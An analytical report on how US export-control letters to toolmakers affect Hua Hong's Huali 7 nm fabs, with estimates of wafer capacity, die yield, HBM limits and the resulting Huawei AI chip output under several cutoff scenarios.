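An ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. The main suppliers are Applied Materials and Axcelis, both American, with Sumitomo Heavy Industries in Japan as an alternative. The Chinese makers, Kingstone and the state-owned CETC, have published little about work on advanced chips. Fab 6 already needs implanters for its 28 nm chips, and many of those machines should also work for a 7 nm line. A new plant would have to buy a full set.

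Cleaning matters more at 7 nm because each extra etch leaves residue that can ruin the next step, but it is also where Hua Hong can most easily do without American companies. Japan's Screen and Tokyo Electron are major suppliers of cleaning tools worldwide. ACM Research, a cleaning specialist based in California with most of its business in Shanghai, had revenue of $901 million in 2025 and expected up to $1.18 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports.

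Polishing tools grind each finished layer flat so that the next pattern is in focus. Applied Materials leads, Ebara of Japan is a strong second, and Hwatsing is the main Chinese supplier. The most delicate polishing steps on a 7 nm chip may still need a Japanese tool, but this is unlikely to stop Huali.

### Inspection and measurement

KLA's tools would be the hardest to replace. A fab needs to find defects a few nanometres across on 300 mm wafers, quickly enough to check thousands of wafers a month, and KLA dominates the market for the optical machines that do this. Hitachi High-Tech of Japan makes the electron microscopes that fabs use to measure line widths, and ASML sells machines that measure whether patterns line up. These machines can do much of the measurement, but they can't fully replace KLA's defect inspection.

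Chinese suppliers accounted for 25% of domestic purchases of measuring equipment in 2025. Much of that equipment was probably for older chips, where the defects that matter are larger. No published evidence shows that a Chinese tool can find, at production speed, the defects that spoil 7 nm chips.

A line that lost access to new KLA tools could keep running at first, because wafers can go through the whole process without inspection. But engineers would take longer to trace faults, and the fab would keep processing bad wafers in the meantime. The delay does the most harm in the first year or two of a new process, the stage Huali has reached.

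### SiCarrier at Fab 6

SiCarrier is the only toolmaker that press reports link by name to the 7 nm work at Fab 6. Tom's Hardware reports that it was founded in Shenzhen in about 2021 and that its main investor is a government-backed fund. Reuters describes SiCarrier as Huawei-backed, and TrendForce reports that the two companies work together. TrendForce also reports that a SiCarrier subsidiary released two chip-design programs in October 2025.

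Most Chinese toolmakers began with one or two kinds of machine, but SiCarrier unveiled about 30 tools in March 2025, covering etching, deposition, measurement and testing. By September 2025 it reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in orders. The United States put SiCarrier on the Entity List in December 2024, which makes it hard for the company to buy American parts for its machines.

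The evidence for SiCarrier's role at Fab 6 comes from one person, who told Reuters in an article carried by Dawn that Huali began 7 nm research in 2025 with support from Chinese equipment suppliers including SiCarrier. The source said SiCarrier had tested its equipment at a facility in Shenzhen that year. SiCarrier did not respond to Reuters. Freifeld's report on the letters repeats the claim without adding a source.

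"Support" could mean that SiCarrier installed a whole range of tools at Fab 6, supplied a few machines for less critical steps, or lent engineers to help with recipes. The tests took place in Shenzhen, about 1,200 km from Fab 6, so they don't show that any SiCarrier tool was working in Shanghai. Reuters could not determine which major equipment suppliers were involved.

SiCarrier's role was most likely limited. Huali reportedly went from starting research to a customer's tape-out in little more than a year, which would have been very hard while also debugging dozens of new machines from a company that had only just shown its products in public. Huali probably used proven American, Japanese and Dutch tools for the hardest steps and tested SiCarrier's machines beside them. That would be a sensible way to prepare for a cutoff, because each Chinese machine that passed would mean one fewer American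 machine to buy for the next expansion.

Huawei has strong reasons to support this. It wants a second source of AI chips, and it is connected to a toolmaker that needs an advanced fab as a test site. Few Chinese fabs other than SMIC's could serve as one.

Hua Hong has also sought suppliers other than SiCarrier. In October 2026, Hua Hong Group signed strategic agreements with four Chinese equipment suppliers at a trade exhibition, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Hua Hong Semiconductor*. Because the parent group signed them, the agreements could cover Fab 6 and Fab 8a. They may be a response to the letters, but Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have also had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers since the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

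### Fab 6

Fab 6 probably had at least one tool for every step of its 7 nm process before the letters went out. If Biren was using the line for a tape-out by March 2026, Huali must have been able to process a wafer from start to finish, unless it sent wafers to another plant for a few steps. Huali also wanted its first production capacity by the end of 2026, and chip tools often take months to arrive and months more to install and adjust, so most of the machines for that first stage would have been in the building or on order by late April.

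The letters may still have blocked machines that Fab 6 had on order. A small line can have only one or two machines for a given step, so a single missing delivery could limit the output of the whole line. Huali could fill some gaps by taking tools from its 28 nm line. But 7 nm wafers need far more etching and deposition than 28 nm wafers, so each 7 nm wafer would displace more than one 28 nm wafer.

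Losing access to spare parts would affect the line more slowly. The plasma in an etcher wears away the chamber as well as the wafer, so fabs have to replace the rings and linings regularly. Independent suppliers, including Chinese ones, can copy many of these. Power supplies, the chucks that hold the wafer, and the software that controls the machine are harder to replace. Inspection tools also need calibration, which the manufacturer normally does. Without KLA's or Lam's engineers, the machines would gradually become less accurate and break down more often.

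Fab 6 is a large plant with many similar machines, so Huali can strip some for parts to keep others running. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. If Huali has a stock of parts and gives up some 28 nm output, it could probably keep a small 7 nm line running for years.

### Fab 8a

If Fab 8a is still under construction, it needs almost all of its tools. The restrictions would therefore hurt it more than a plant that already has its American tools, because installed tools will keep working for some time.

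Unlike Fab 6, Fab 8a has no existing recipes to protect, so Huali can choose Japanese, Dutch and Chinese machines from the start and develop the process around them. It can also test Chinese tools at Fab 6 and order more of the ones that work. Developing a new process this way would take longer than copying a finished Fab 6 line, and Huali would still have no good substitute for KLA's defect inspection tools. Fab 8a would also depend on Japanese and Dutch export policy for many of its most important tools.

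How much Hua Hong needs American tools at Fab 8a depends heavily on what the plant is for. Chinese tools are much stronger at 28 nm than at 7 nm, because most 28 nm layers need only one exposure. If the plant turned out to be an ordinary 28 nm expansion, Hua Hong could equip most of it without American companies.

### What stockpiled tools would change

Stockpiles could narrow the difference between the two plants. Chinese chipmakers spent a record $49.5 billion on fab equipment in 2024, and buyers who feared new controls had good reason to order early. Nobody has reported what Hua Hong has in storage. If Huali had already bought and stored American tools for Fab 8a, the letters would have come too late to stop the plant's first stage.

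For a working line, though, Huali would need a balanced set of machines, because 50 spare etchers can't replace a missing inspection tool. It would also have had to choose the machines before it knew exactly what its 7 nm process required. American engineers normally install new tools and bring them up to specification, but Huali would have to do that itself or hire former employees of the toolmakers. For Fab 6, a few years' supply of spare parts might be more useful than any number of new machines.

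The group may also have a source of tools in Wuxi. In September, according to DIGITIMES, the listed company was preparing a $4.17 billion expansion there that would add 55,000 wafers a month. The letters probably still allow American companies to supply it, and many of the cleaning, implantation, deposition and etching tools that a 40 nm plant buys would also be useful in a 7 nm line. Moving them to Shanghai would break American rules and leave gaps at Wuxi. It would also do little to provide the epitaxy and inspection machines that Huali most needs, because a 40 nm plant has no reason to order the best ones.

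## How many AI chips the planned capacity could produce

Huali's first 7 nm line could supply the silicon for roughly 460,000 Huawei AI chips a year, a little over half of what Huawei made in 2025. This estimate assumes that the line runs at full capacity, matches SMIC's yield, and makes one of Huawei's older designs. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from about 140,000 to more than two million. Most of these chips would need high-bandwidth memory, which is very scarce in China, so Hua Hong's wafers may add far fewer finished AI chips than these numbers suggest.

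### The planned capacity

The only public figure for either plant is "a few thousand" 7 nm wafers a month at Huali by the end of 2026, from the March Reuters article carried by Dawn. The article gives no target or date for the later expansion. The calculations below use 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 wafers a month.

No source gives a capacity for Fab 8a. The floor area of the Kangqiao project, the fab's most likely site, can't be used to estimate one because it doesn't show how much of the building would hold a 7 nm line.

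### From wafers to finished chips

A large AI chip usually contains several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two computing dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 mm² each for its 2026 model, the Ascend 950, probably to improve yield.

The 910C, a 7 nm design that predates SMIC's N+3 process, is a better guide than the 950 to what Huali might make first. Epoch AI reports that the 950's computing dies use N+3, and Huali would more likely start with the older N+2.

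A common approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ S − πd ÷ √(2S),

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 665 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, the result is 106 − 26 = 80.

If 40% of those dies work, each wafer provides 32 good ones. At 3,000 wafers a month, the line would make 96,000 good dies, enough for 48,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of these survive packaging, when a factory joins the dies and memory into one unit. That leaves about 38,000 finished chips a month, or 460,000 a year.

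### What yield to expect

Yield is the least certain number in the calculation. Nobody has published a figure for Huali, and the public estimates for SMIC are rough. *China Semiconductor Fabrication*, a general online guide, gives yields of 30–50% for SMIC's advanced processes, compared with more than 80% at TSMC. Its single SMIC range covers both small phone chips and large AI dies, which should have very different yields.

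Epoch AI gives an example that takes size into account. If 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips worked, the same density of flaws would spoil all but 12% of 800 mm² dies. The calculation assumes that flaws land at random:

yield = e^(−flaws per cm² × die area in cm²).

A 70% yield for a 137 mm² die implies about 0.26 flaws per square centimetre. At that density, about 18% of the 910C's dies and about 35% of the 950's would be free of flaws. The 70% yield is an assumption, but the comparison shows that Huawei had good reason to make the dies smaller.

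The 18% figure probably underestimates the share of usable dies, because it leaves out those that spare circuits can save. The 40% in the worked example is the middle of the range for SMIC, which has made 7 nm chips for years. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) still called SMIC's 7 nm yields poor and partly blamed the size of the Ascend dies. Huali's first-year yield is likely to fall between 18% and 40%.

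| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Yield of 910C dies (665 mm²) | 18% | 40% | 50% |
| Good 910C dies per month | 29,000 | 96,000 | 200,000 |
| Finished 910Cs per year | 138,000 | 461,000 | 960,000 |
| Yield of 950 dies (400 mm²) at the same flaw density | 35% | 58% | 66% |
| Finished 950s per year | 480,000 | 1.2 million | 2.3 million |

Yield affects the 910C estimate most, but only slightly more than the number of wafers does. Between the low and high cases, yield rises by a factor of 2.8 and the number of wafers by a factor of 2.5. The number of wafers matters more than yield for the 950, which has smaller dies.

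The choice of chip matters about as much as either. In the middle case, the same wafers make 2.6 times as many 950s as 910Cs, but each 950 contains much less silicon and has less computing power. Epoch AI compares chips with Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that began shipping in 2022. Its figures imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the rated computing power of an H100, and a 950 about 0.5 times. Huali would therefore get about 65% more rated computing power by making 950s instead of 910Cs.

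Huali could make Huawei's 950 only if it had a working N+3 process or Huawei redesigned the chip for N+2. The redesigned die would be about 22% larger, so each wafer would hold about 115 dies instead of 143.

All these annual figures assume a full year at full capacity, which Huali will not have in 2027. If the line were ready on 1 January and the first finished chips came out five months later, the middle case would give about 270,000 910Cs in 2027. Huali would also have to set aside some wafers for testing and for Biren.

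Fab 8a's output can only be estimated per unit of capacity. At the middle yields, every 1,000 wafers a month would provide about 154,000 910Cs or 400,000 950s a year. A 7 nm line with capacity for 10,000 wafers a month could therefore supply the silicon for more AI chips than Huawei was expected to make in 2026. So Fab 8a could matter much more than the first line at Fab 6, if it is meant for 7 nm chips at all.

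### How this compares with SMIC and China's targets

| Comparison | Wafers per month | Huali's 3,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, 2026 forecast (Patel and colleagues) | 60,000 | 5% |
| China's advanced output, early 2026 (Nikkei, in TrendForce) | under 20,000 | over 15% |
| China's target for 2027–28 (Nikkei, in TrendForce) | 100,000 | 3% |
| TSMC's production on all processes (heise) | about 1.3 million | 0.2% |

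The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Patel and colleagues called their numbers conservative and expected SMIC to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an earlier article from the same firm, SemiAnalysis, put SMIC at nearly 50,000 in 2025. Nikkei's sources, as TrendForce summarised them, said that all of China made fewer than 20,000. They may have counted wafers produced, while SemiAnalysis counted installed capacity, or they may have used a stricter definition of "advanced". TrendForce's summary also doesn't give a period for the Nikkei figures, though such figures are usually monthly.

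China's national targets exceed anything reported for Huali. Some of Nikkei's sources said Beijing wanted to add another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm class logic chips* quotes the bank UBS as hearing of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 a month by the end of 2027. Hua Hong's first few thousand wafers would be a very small part of this effort. To contribute a tenth of the 100,000, it would need roughly three times the capacity in the middle case.

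### How this compares with Huawei and Nvidia

Huawei's own output is small enough for Huali's line to matter. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same figure for expected 2026 shipments.

An earlier Bloomberg report, summarised in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, gave lower numbers for 2026: about 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. At two dies per chip, that total is enough for about 800,000 chips.

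For 2027, Huawei has given launch dates but apparently no production target. It will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). The 960DT launch is three quarters ahead of the original schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), but an earlier launch doesn't mean Huawei can make more chips. In September 2026, it put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

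The comparison with Nvidia has to allow for how much each chip can do. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei, but the gap in computing power is much wider:

| | H100-equivalents per year | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2026 | 23 million | 100% |
| Huawei, 2026 | 880,000 | under 4% |
| Huali, middle case, making 950s | 600,000 | 2.6% |
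| Huali, middle case, making 910Cs | 360,000 | 1.6% |

These figures measure peak arithmetic speed, so they favor Huawei, whose less mature software probably leaves more of each chip's capacity unused. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the overall gap at about 25 times. Even with Huali's whole line added to Huawei's output, Nvidia would still produce more than 15 times as much computing power.

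For Huawei, though, a line that added 40% to 70% to its computing output would be a large gain. Such a small line could do this because Huawei's AI chips don't need many wafers. At the low and middle yields in the first table, all 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would take only about 5,500 to 10,700 wafers a month. Some of the 910Cs probably contain dies that Huawei bought from TSMC before 2026, which would lower the number. On SemiAnalysis' figures, SMIC could have supplied all 1.5 million chips with less than a fifth of its advanced capacity.

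### Why a second supplier matters

Chinese designers are short of wafers, which would be odd if SMIC had any to spare. In July 2026, Liang and Li described 15 chipmakers seeking SMIC's 7 nm capacity. A few days earlier, *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reported that Huawei had secured 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity for the year and Cambricon, another AI chip designer, 11%.

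The unequal shares help explain the shortage. Huawei also uses SMIC to make phone processors, which sell in the tens of millions and are more profitable for the foundry because they are small. After Huawei and Cambricon, 46% of SMIC's advanced capacity is left for the 13 other AI chip companies and everyone else who wants advanced chips. That is about 28,000 wafers a month if SMIC can process 60,000, but only about 9,000 if it can process 20,000.

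Huali's 3,000 wafers a month would be a large supply for one of these smaller companies. The 11% allocated to Cambricon, China's second-largest AI chip customer at SMIC, would be 6,600 wafers a month on the higher estimate of SMIC's capacity and 2,200 on the lower one, so Huali's first line could roughly match it. Biren has a clear use for such a supply. Its revenue grew nearly 2,000% from a year earlier to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026).

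A second supplier would also make SMIC's customers less dependent on it. In an August article for Tom's Hardware, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, James (2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity across all processes and telling customers to expect higher prices. Even a small rival would give them an alternative if SMIC turned them away or had trouble at one of its plants.

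How much the smaller designers benefit depends on how much of the line's capacity Huawei takes. Huawei has helped Hua Hong with its 7 nm process and may expect priority. The smaller designers may also have other new options. Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei was building its own network of fabs, and Nikkei's sources named two Huawei-linked companies in southern China, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, that were preparing to make advanced chips. Biren and Cambricon might still prefer Huali, since using the Huawei-linked fabs would give their biggest competitor control of their supply.

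Demand for Chinese wafers probably rose again in November. Foreign foundries could previously make commercial chips at 16 nm and below for mainland Chinese designers without a US licence, as long as the foundry or an approved packaging company certified that each chip had no more than 30 billion transistors. Zheng (2026) reports in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*, published in the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer*, that the US rule of 16 November closed this route. New phone, car and networking chips now need either a licence or a US ruling that they are not controlled. Zheng also mentions unconfirmed market reports that TSMC has paused affected orders.

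This weakens an assumption behind SemiAnalysis' view that SMIC had plenty of capacity. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that SMIC could devote more capacity to AI chips because other Chinese companies, such as the phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi, could have their phone processors made at TSMC. If those orders move to SMIC, AI chip designers will face more competition for wafers. Huali could then increase the supply of AI chips by making phone or car chips that would otherwise occupy SMIC's lines, even if it made no AI chips itself.

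### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

An AI chip's computing dies are useless if data reaches them too slowly. Most large AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the computing dies. A 910C needs eight stacks of it. The number of finished chips depends on whichever part runs out first:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip).

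Once HBM supply limits chip output, more wafers from Hua Hong only add unused dies. Patel and colleagues thought HBM was already the limit in 2025. They expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but forecast that Huawei would ship only 805,000 chips in total, including those with TSMC dies. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

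China got through 2025 on foreign memory. Its companies had bought about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026 and breaks down Huawei's output that year by the memory each chip uses:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
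| 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative. Its estimate for Chinese HBM has somewhat better support, since Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted that CXMT, China's main maker of this memory, would produce enough in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. But the two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' figures for CXMT's capacity.

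The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would need only about 600 to 1,000 logic wafers a month. SMIC could make many times that number, so the first line at Huali would add almost nothing to Huawei's output of these chips.

The 910C best suits Huali's probable process, but it may be an especially poor product for Huali to make in 2027 because Huawei will have the least memory for it. The 910C has relied on foreign memory that will be mostly gone by then, so additional 910Cs would have to use the same scarce Chinese HBM as Huawei's newer chips. Each 910C carries 128 GB, while the smaller version of the 950DT needs only 96 GB.

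### Packaging

Packaging will probably limit production less than memory does. Epoch AI considers it a Chinese strength, because foreign chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. Still, each failed package can waste two good dies and all the memory beside them. If only 60% of packages worked instead of 80%, output in the middle case would fall from 461,000 910Cs a year to about 346,000. Packaging will also get harder as Huawei puts more silicon into each chip.

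Epoch AI assumes that memory will limit production more than packaging or the supply of computing dies through 2028. If that assumption is wrong, its estimates for chips with Chinese HBM would be upper bounds.

### When extra wafers would add AI chips

The 950PR is the clearest exception to the memory limit because it doesn't seem to use HBM. It uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large amounts. This memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so the chip is poorly suited to generating long answers, when a model has to reread its stored data for every word or so. It is better at processing the user's prompt, which takes more arithmetic for each byte of data. If SMIC's lines were full, extra wafers could be used to make more 950PRs, but Huali would need N+3 or a redesigned chip to produce them.

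More Chinese HBM would also help, though it may take years before it makes Huali's wafers necessary. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then produce about a million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese HBM. Huawei's main chip in 2028 would be the 960, which is supposed to be twice as fast as the 950. If it achieves this with twice as much silicon, a million 960s a year would need roughly 5,000 to 8,300 wafers a month. SMIC could probably still make that many alone, unless phone and car chips were taking up most of its capacity.

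Huawei could use more wafers by designing chips with more computing silicon for each gigabyte of memory. Nvidia may do this with a future model because HBM is in short supply everywhere. This would get more computing out of the same memory for some kinds of work. Epoch AI notes that it could shift the bottleneck back to the supply of advanced wafers, and extra capacity at Fab 6 or Fab 8a would then be worth much more to Huawei.

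## How far the cutoff reduces or delays output

The cutoff could reduce Fab 6's output through the end of 2027 by about 27,000 to 200,000 AI chips, depending mainly on how many American tools the plant had received before the letters went out. Fab 8a would probably not have finished any chips by then, so most of the effect there would come in 2028 or later. Companies and governments have disclosed little since April that directly concerns either plant.

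### Three outcomes for Fab 6

The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts. They use the middle case from the chip calculation, in which each wafer yields 12.8 finished Huawei 910Cs. Without the letters, the line would start running 3,000 wafers a month on 1 January 2027. A wafer takes about five months to become a finished chip, so only wafers started by the end of July count towards 2027 output.

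All three outcomes assume that Washington grants no licences. This is realistic, because Washington is slow to approve American tools even for companies from allied countries. *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it was still withholding approval for a memory-chip plant that South Korea's SK Hynix runs in Dalian, China.

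- **Tools already in place.** Huali had installed or stored every machine it needed before late April 2026. It still loses 10% of its wafers because it can't get American parts and engineers when machines break down.
- **Tools replaced late.** Huali needed three machines for one step and has only one, which limits the whole line to 1,000 wafers a month. Japanese or Chinese machines bring it up to 3,000 on 1 July 2027, but the share of dies that work falls from 40% to 30%.
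- **Tools never replaced.** The line stays at 1,000 wafers a month, with 30% of dies working.

| Fab 6 | Wafers started by end of July 2027 | Wafers lost or delayed | 910Cs lost or delayed by end of 2027 | 910Cs per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 21,000 | None | None | 461,000 |
| Tools already in place | 18,900 | 2,100 | 27,000 | 415,000 |
| Tools replaced late | 9,000 | 12,000 | 182,000 | 346,000 |
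| Tools never replaced | 7,000 | 14,000 | 202,000 | 115,000 |

Output at the end of 2027 is almost the same in the last two outcomes, although one is a delay and the other is a permanent reduction. In 2028, the line with replacement tools makes three times as many chips as the line without them.

The size of the loss also depends on how well the line would have performed without the letters. Under the low and high assumptions from the chip calculation, the whole line would produce between about 80,000 and 560,000 910Cs by the end of 2027, and the cutoff can't remove more than that. The loss of usable AI chips could be much smaller, because many of these dies might have lacked high-bandwidth memory.

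Fab 6 is probably somewhere between the first two outcomes. Before the letters, it seems to have had at least one machine for every step, but making 3,000 wafers a month requires several machines for the slowest steps, and some of those may still have been on order.

### Three outcomes for Fab 8a

If Fab 8a is the second phase of the Kangqiao site, its buildings should be finished around mid-2027. Huali would then need months to install and adjust the tools, and the first wafers would take another five months. On that schedule, the plant would finish no chips by the end of 2027 even with American tools, so the cutoff would not reduce its output by that date in any of the three outcomes.

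The letters could reduce the plant's chip output in 2027 only if construction ran on the earliest possible schedule, with buildings ready in August 2026 and a line starting on 1 April 2027. The table uses that schedule and a 7 nm line with a capacity of 5,000 wafers a month. Nobody has published the plant's capacity, so the 5,000 is a placeholder that can be scaled up or down.

If Huali has stockpiled the tools, the line opens two months late because Huali has to install them without American engineers. If it hasn't, replacing them takes a year and lowers the share of working dies to 30%. If Huali can't replace them, the line never opens.

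| Fab 8a, earliest schedule | Wafers started by end of July 2027 | Wafers lost or delayed | 910Cs lost or delayed by end of 2027 | 910Cs per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 20,000 | None | None | 768,000 |
| Tools stockpiled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 128,000 | 768,000 |
| Tools replaced late | 0 | 20,000 | 256,000 | 576,000 |
| Tools never replaced | 0 | 20,000 | 256,000 | 0 |

The last column matters most. The difference between replacing the tools late and never replacing them is 576,000 chips a year, more than Fab 6's entire first line would make. China's AI chip supply could therefore depend more on whether Japan and the Netherlands let their companies equip Fab 8a than on how the letters affect Fab 6. If Fab 8a turns out to be an ordinary 28 nm plant, the letters would not reduce China's output of advanced AI chips there.

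### What the toolmakers have told investors

Applied Materials held an earnings call on 14 May 2026, about two weeks after news of the letters broke. Neither chief executive Gary Dickerson nor finance chief Brice Hill mentioned the letters or Hua Hong in their prepared remarks, published as *Q2 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Hill expected the company's China business to be "flat to slightly higher" in 2026. If Applied had received a letter, as Reuters' sources believed, it evidently expected other Chinese customers to make up for most of the sales it would lose.

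In October 2025, Applied Materials forecast that a broader rule on Chinese customers would reduce its 2026 revenue by $600 million, according to Reuters' *Applied Materials flags $600 million revenue hit in 2026*. It gave no such figure in the May remarks, which suggests that it expected the letters to cost it less than that. This is weak evidence, because the company could have included the loss in its forecast without saying so.

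Total revenue doesn't show how much the toolmakers lost. Applied's revenue for the fiscal year ending in October 2026 rose more than 21% to a record $34.4 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Applied Materials Inc Earnings*. KLA's quarterly revenue rose from about $3.4 billion before the letters to $3.66 billion in the June quarter and $4.14 billion in the September quarter, I-Connect007 reports. If KLA had lost $100 million a quarter from the two plants, growth of $700 million elsewhere would have hidden it. Applied's and KLA's results are also a poor guide to Lam Research's losses, because Lam gets a larger share of its revenue from China than either company.

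One of Reuters' sources warned that suppliers could lose billions of dollars, but a rough calculation suggests this is plausible only if Fab 8a is a large plant. Fab 9 in Wuxi cost $6.7 billion for 83,000 wafers a month, or about $81 million per 1,000 wafers. If a 7 nm line costs three times as much and half the money goes to American toolmakers, Fab 6's first 3,000 wafers a month would be worth about $360 million to them, and less if some of the tools had already arrived. On the same assumptions, losing $2 billion in sales would take a 7 nm line of about 17,000 wafers a month.

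### What has happened at Hua Hong

The listed company, now called Hua Hong Grace, warned in its August half-year report that it buys much of its main equipment and materials abroad, and that changes to export controls could restrict production. The report's risk section is general and doesn't mention the letters, Fab 6 or Fab 8a.

The company's revenue rose 19.4% in the first half to 9.57 billion yuan, and its spending on plant and other long-term assets rose 34% to 8.85 billion. By the end of June it had moved in all the tools for Fab 9's planned capacity. Its fabs ran at 102.8% of their rated capacity in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *China’s 2nd-largest Foundry Hua Hong Unveils US$2B Wuxi Expansion* (2026). This suggests that the letters did not seriously disrupt the group's older fabs, but the figures cover neither of the targeted plants.

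Now that Hua Hong Grace owns Huali Micro, it has to disclose that company's dealings with the rest of the group. Its stock-exchange filing of 21 October includes a lease under which Huali Integrated, the apparent owner of Fab 6, rents manufacturing equipment to Huali Micro until the end of 2026. The rent was only 23 million yuan (about $3 million) in 2025, so the lease probably covers few machines. But the two companies already share tools, and Huali Integrated could take these back just as its 7 nm line is due to open.

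Huali Micro sold $43 million of goods to group companies in the first half of 2026, compared with $33 million in all of 2025, according to the same filing. The company attributes the increase to ordinary demand, which is the more likely explanation. Fab 6 could instead be passing some work to Fab 5 to make room for 7 nm wafers, but Fab 5 can't make 28 nm chips.

Neither Applied's prepared remarks nor the business review in Hua Hong Grace's report mentions a cancelled order. As of early December, Huali's reported deadline for 7 nm capacity, the end of 2026, had not yet passed.

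The clearest change since April is Hua Hong's public support for Chinese tools. On 1 August, Hua Hong Grace's chairman, Bai Peng, promised closer joint development with the toolmaker AMEC and faster adoption of Chinese equipment, according to the Chinese news service Cailianshe. Four toolmakers signed agreements with Hua Hong Group in October: AMEC, Naura, ACM Research's Shanghai company and Hwatsing.

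Eastmoney, a Chinese financial news service, describes the four as the main domestic suppliers for older and specialty processes and lists their fields as deposition, etching, cleaning and polishing. The list omits inspection, where Huali would find American tools hardest to replace. Eastmoney also quotes the brokerage CITIC Securities as finding that orders for Chinese tools were growing quickly and deliveries were tight. Even a Chinese machine that works well at 7 nm might therefore arrive late.

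### Whether the cutoff is worth it

Supporters of the letters, such as Chris McGuire, who called them "overdue" in The Standard, mostly complain that the letters came too late and cover too little. FDD argues that Washington can't fully stop China from expanding its foundries while ASML services machines there and Tokyo Electron sells to Chinese companies. It wants the United States to press Japan and the Netherlands for tighter controls, and to threaten its own restrictions on Japanese and Dutch tools that contain American technology.

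The timing supports calling the restrictions on Fab 6 "overdue". Huali reportedly began its 7 nm work in 2025, so letters sent that year could have blocked many of the tools for the first line. But officials would have had less evidence then and might have cut off a plant that made only 28 nm chips. For Fab 8a, the letters came early enough to matter, though foreign toolmakers could replace much of the lost supply.

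Even an incomplete measure could have some value. If Huali had to replace tools late at Fab 6, the 182,000 lost 910Cs would represent about a sixth of the computing power in Huawei's expected 2026 output, but well under 1% of Nvidia's output. The letters therefore hold back Huawei more than they widen the American lead.

The industry worries that American companies will lose sales to competitors. In 2026 the immediate cost was probably small, because toolmakers had more orders than they could easily fill and could often sell a machine barred from Shanghai to another customer. Applied told investors that its top priority was increasing output and that it had nearly doubled its manufacturing capacity.

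American toolmakers lose more than the initial sale when a fab buys a Japanese etcher. The fab also buys Japanese parts and repairs for years afterwards, and may choose the same supplier for its next line. Services brought in about a fifth of Applied's revenue in the spring quarter. They made up 22.7% of KLA's revenue in the quarter before the letters, according to MetaTrader's *KLA Q3 Earnings Surpass Estimates, Revenues Increase Year over Year*. Losing these customers may hurt American companies more when demand for tools eventually falls than it does now.

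Beijing objects to American export controls in general but has said little about these letters. After the foreign ministry's short reply in April, the strongest statement came on 4 June, when commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian was asked about the guidance on AI chip sales, not the letters. She accused Washington of abusing export controls in the name of national security, harming Chinese companies and destabilising global chip supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

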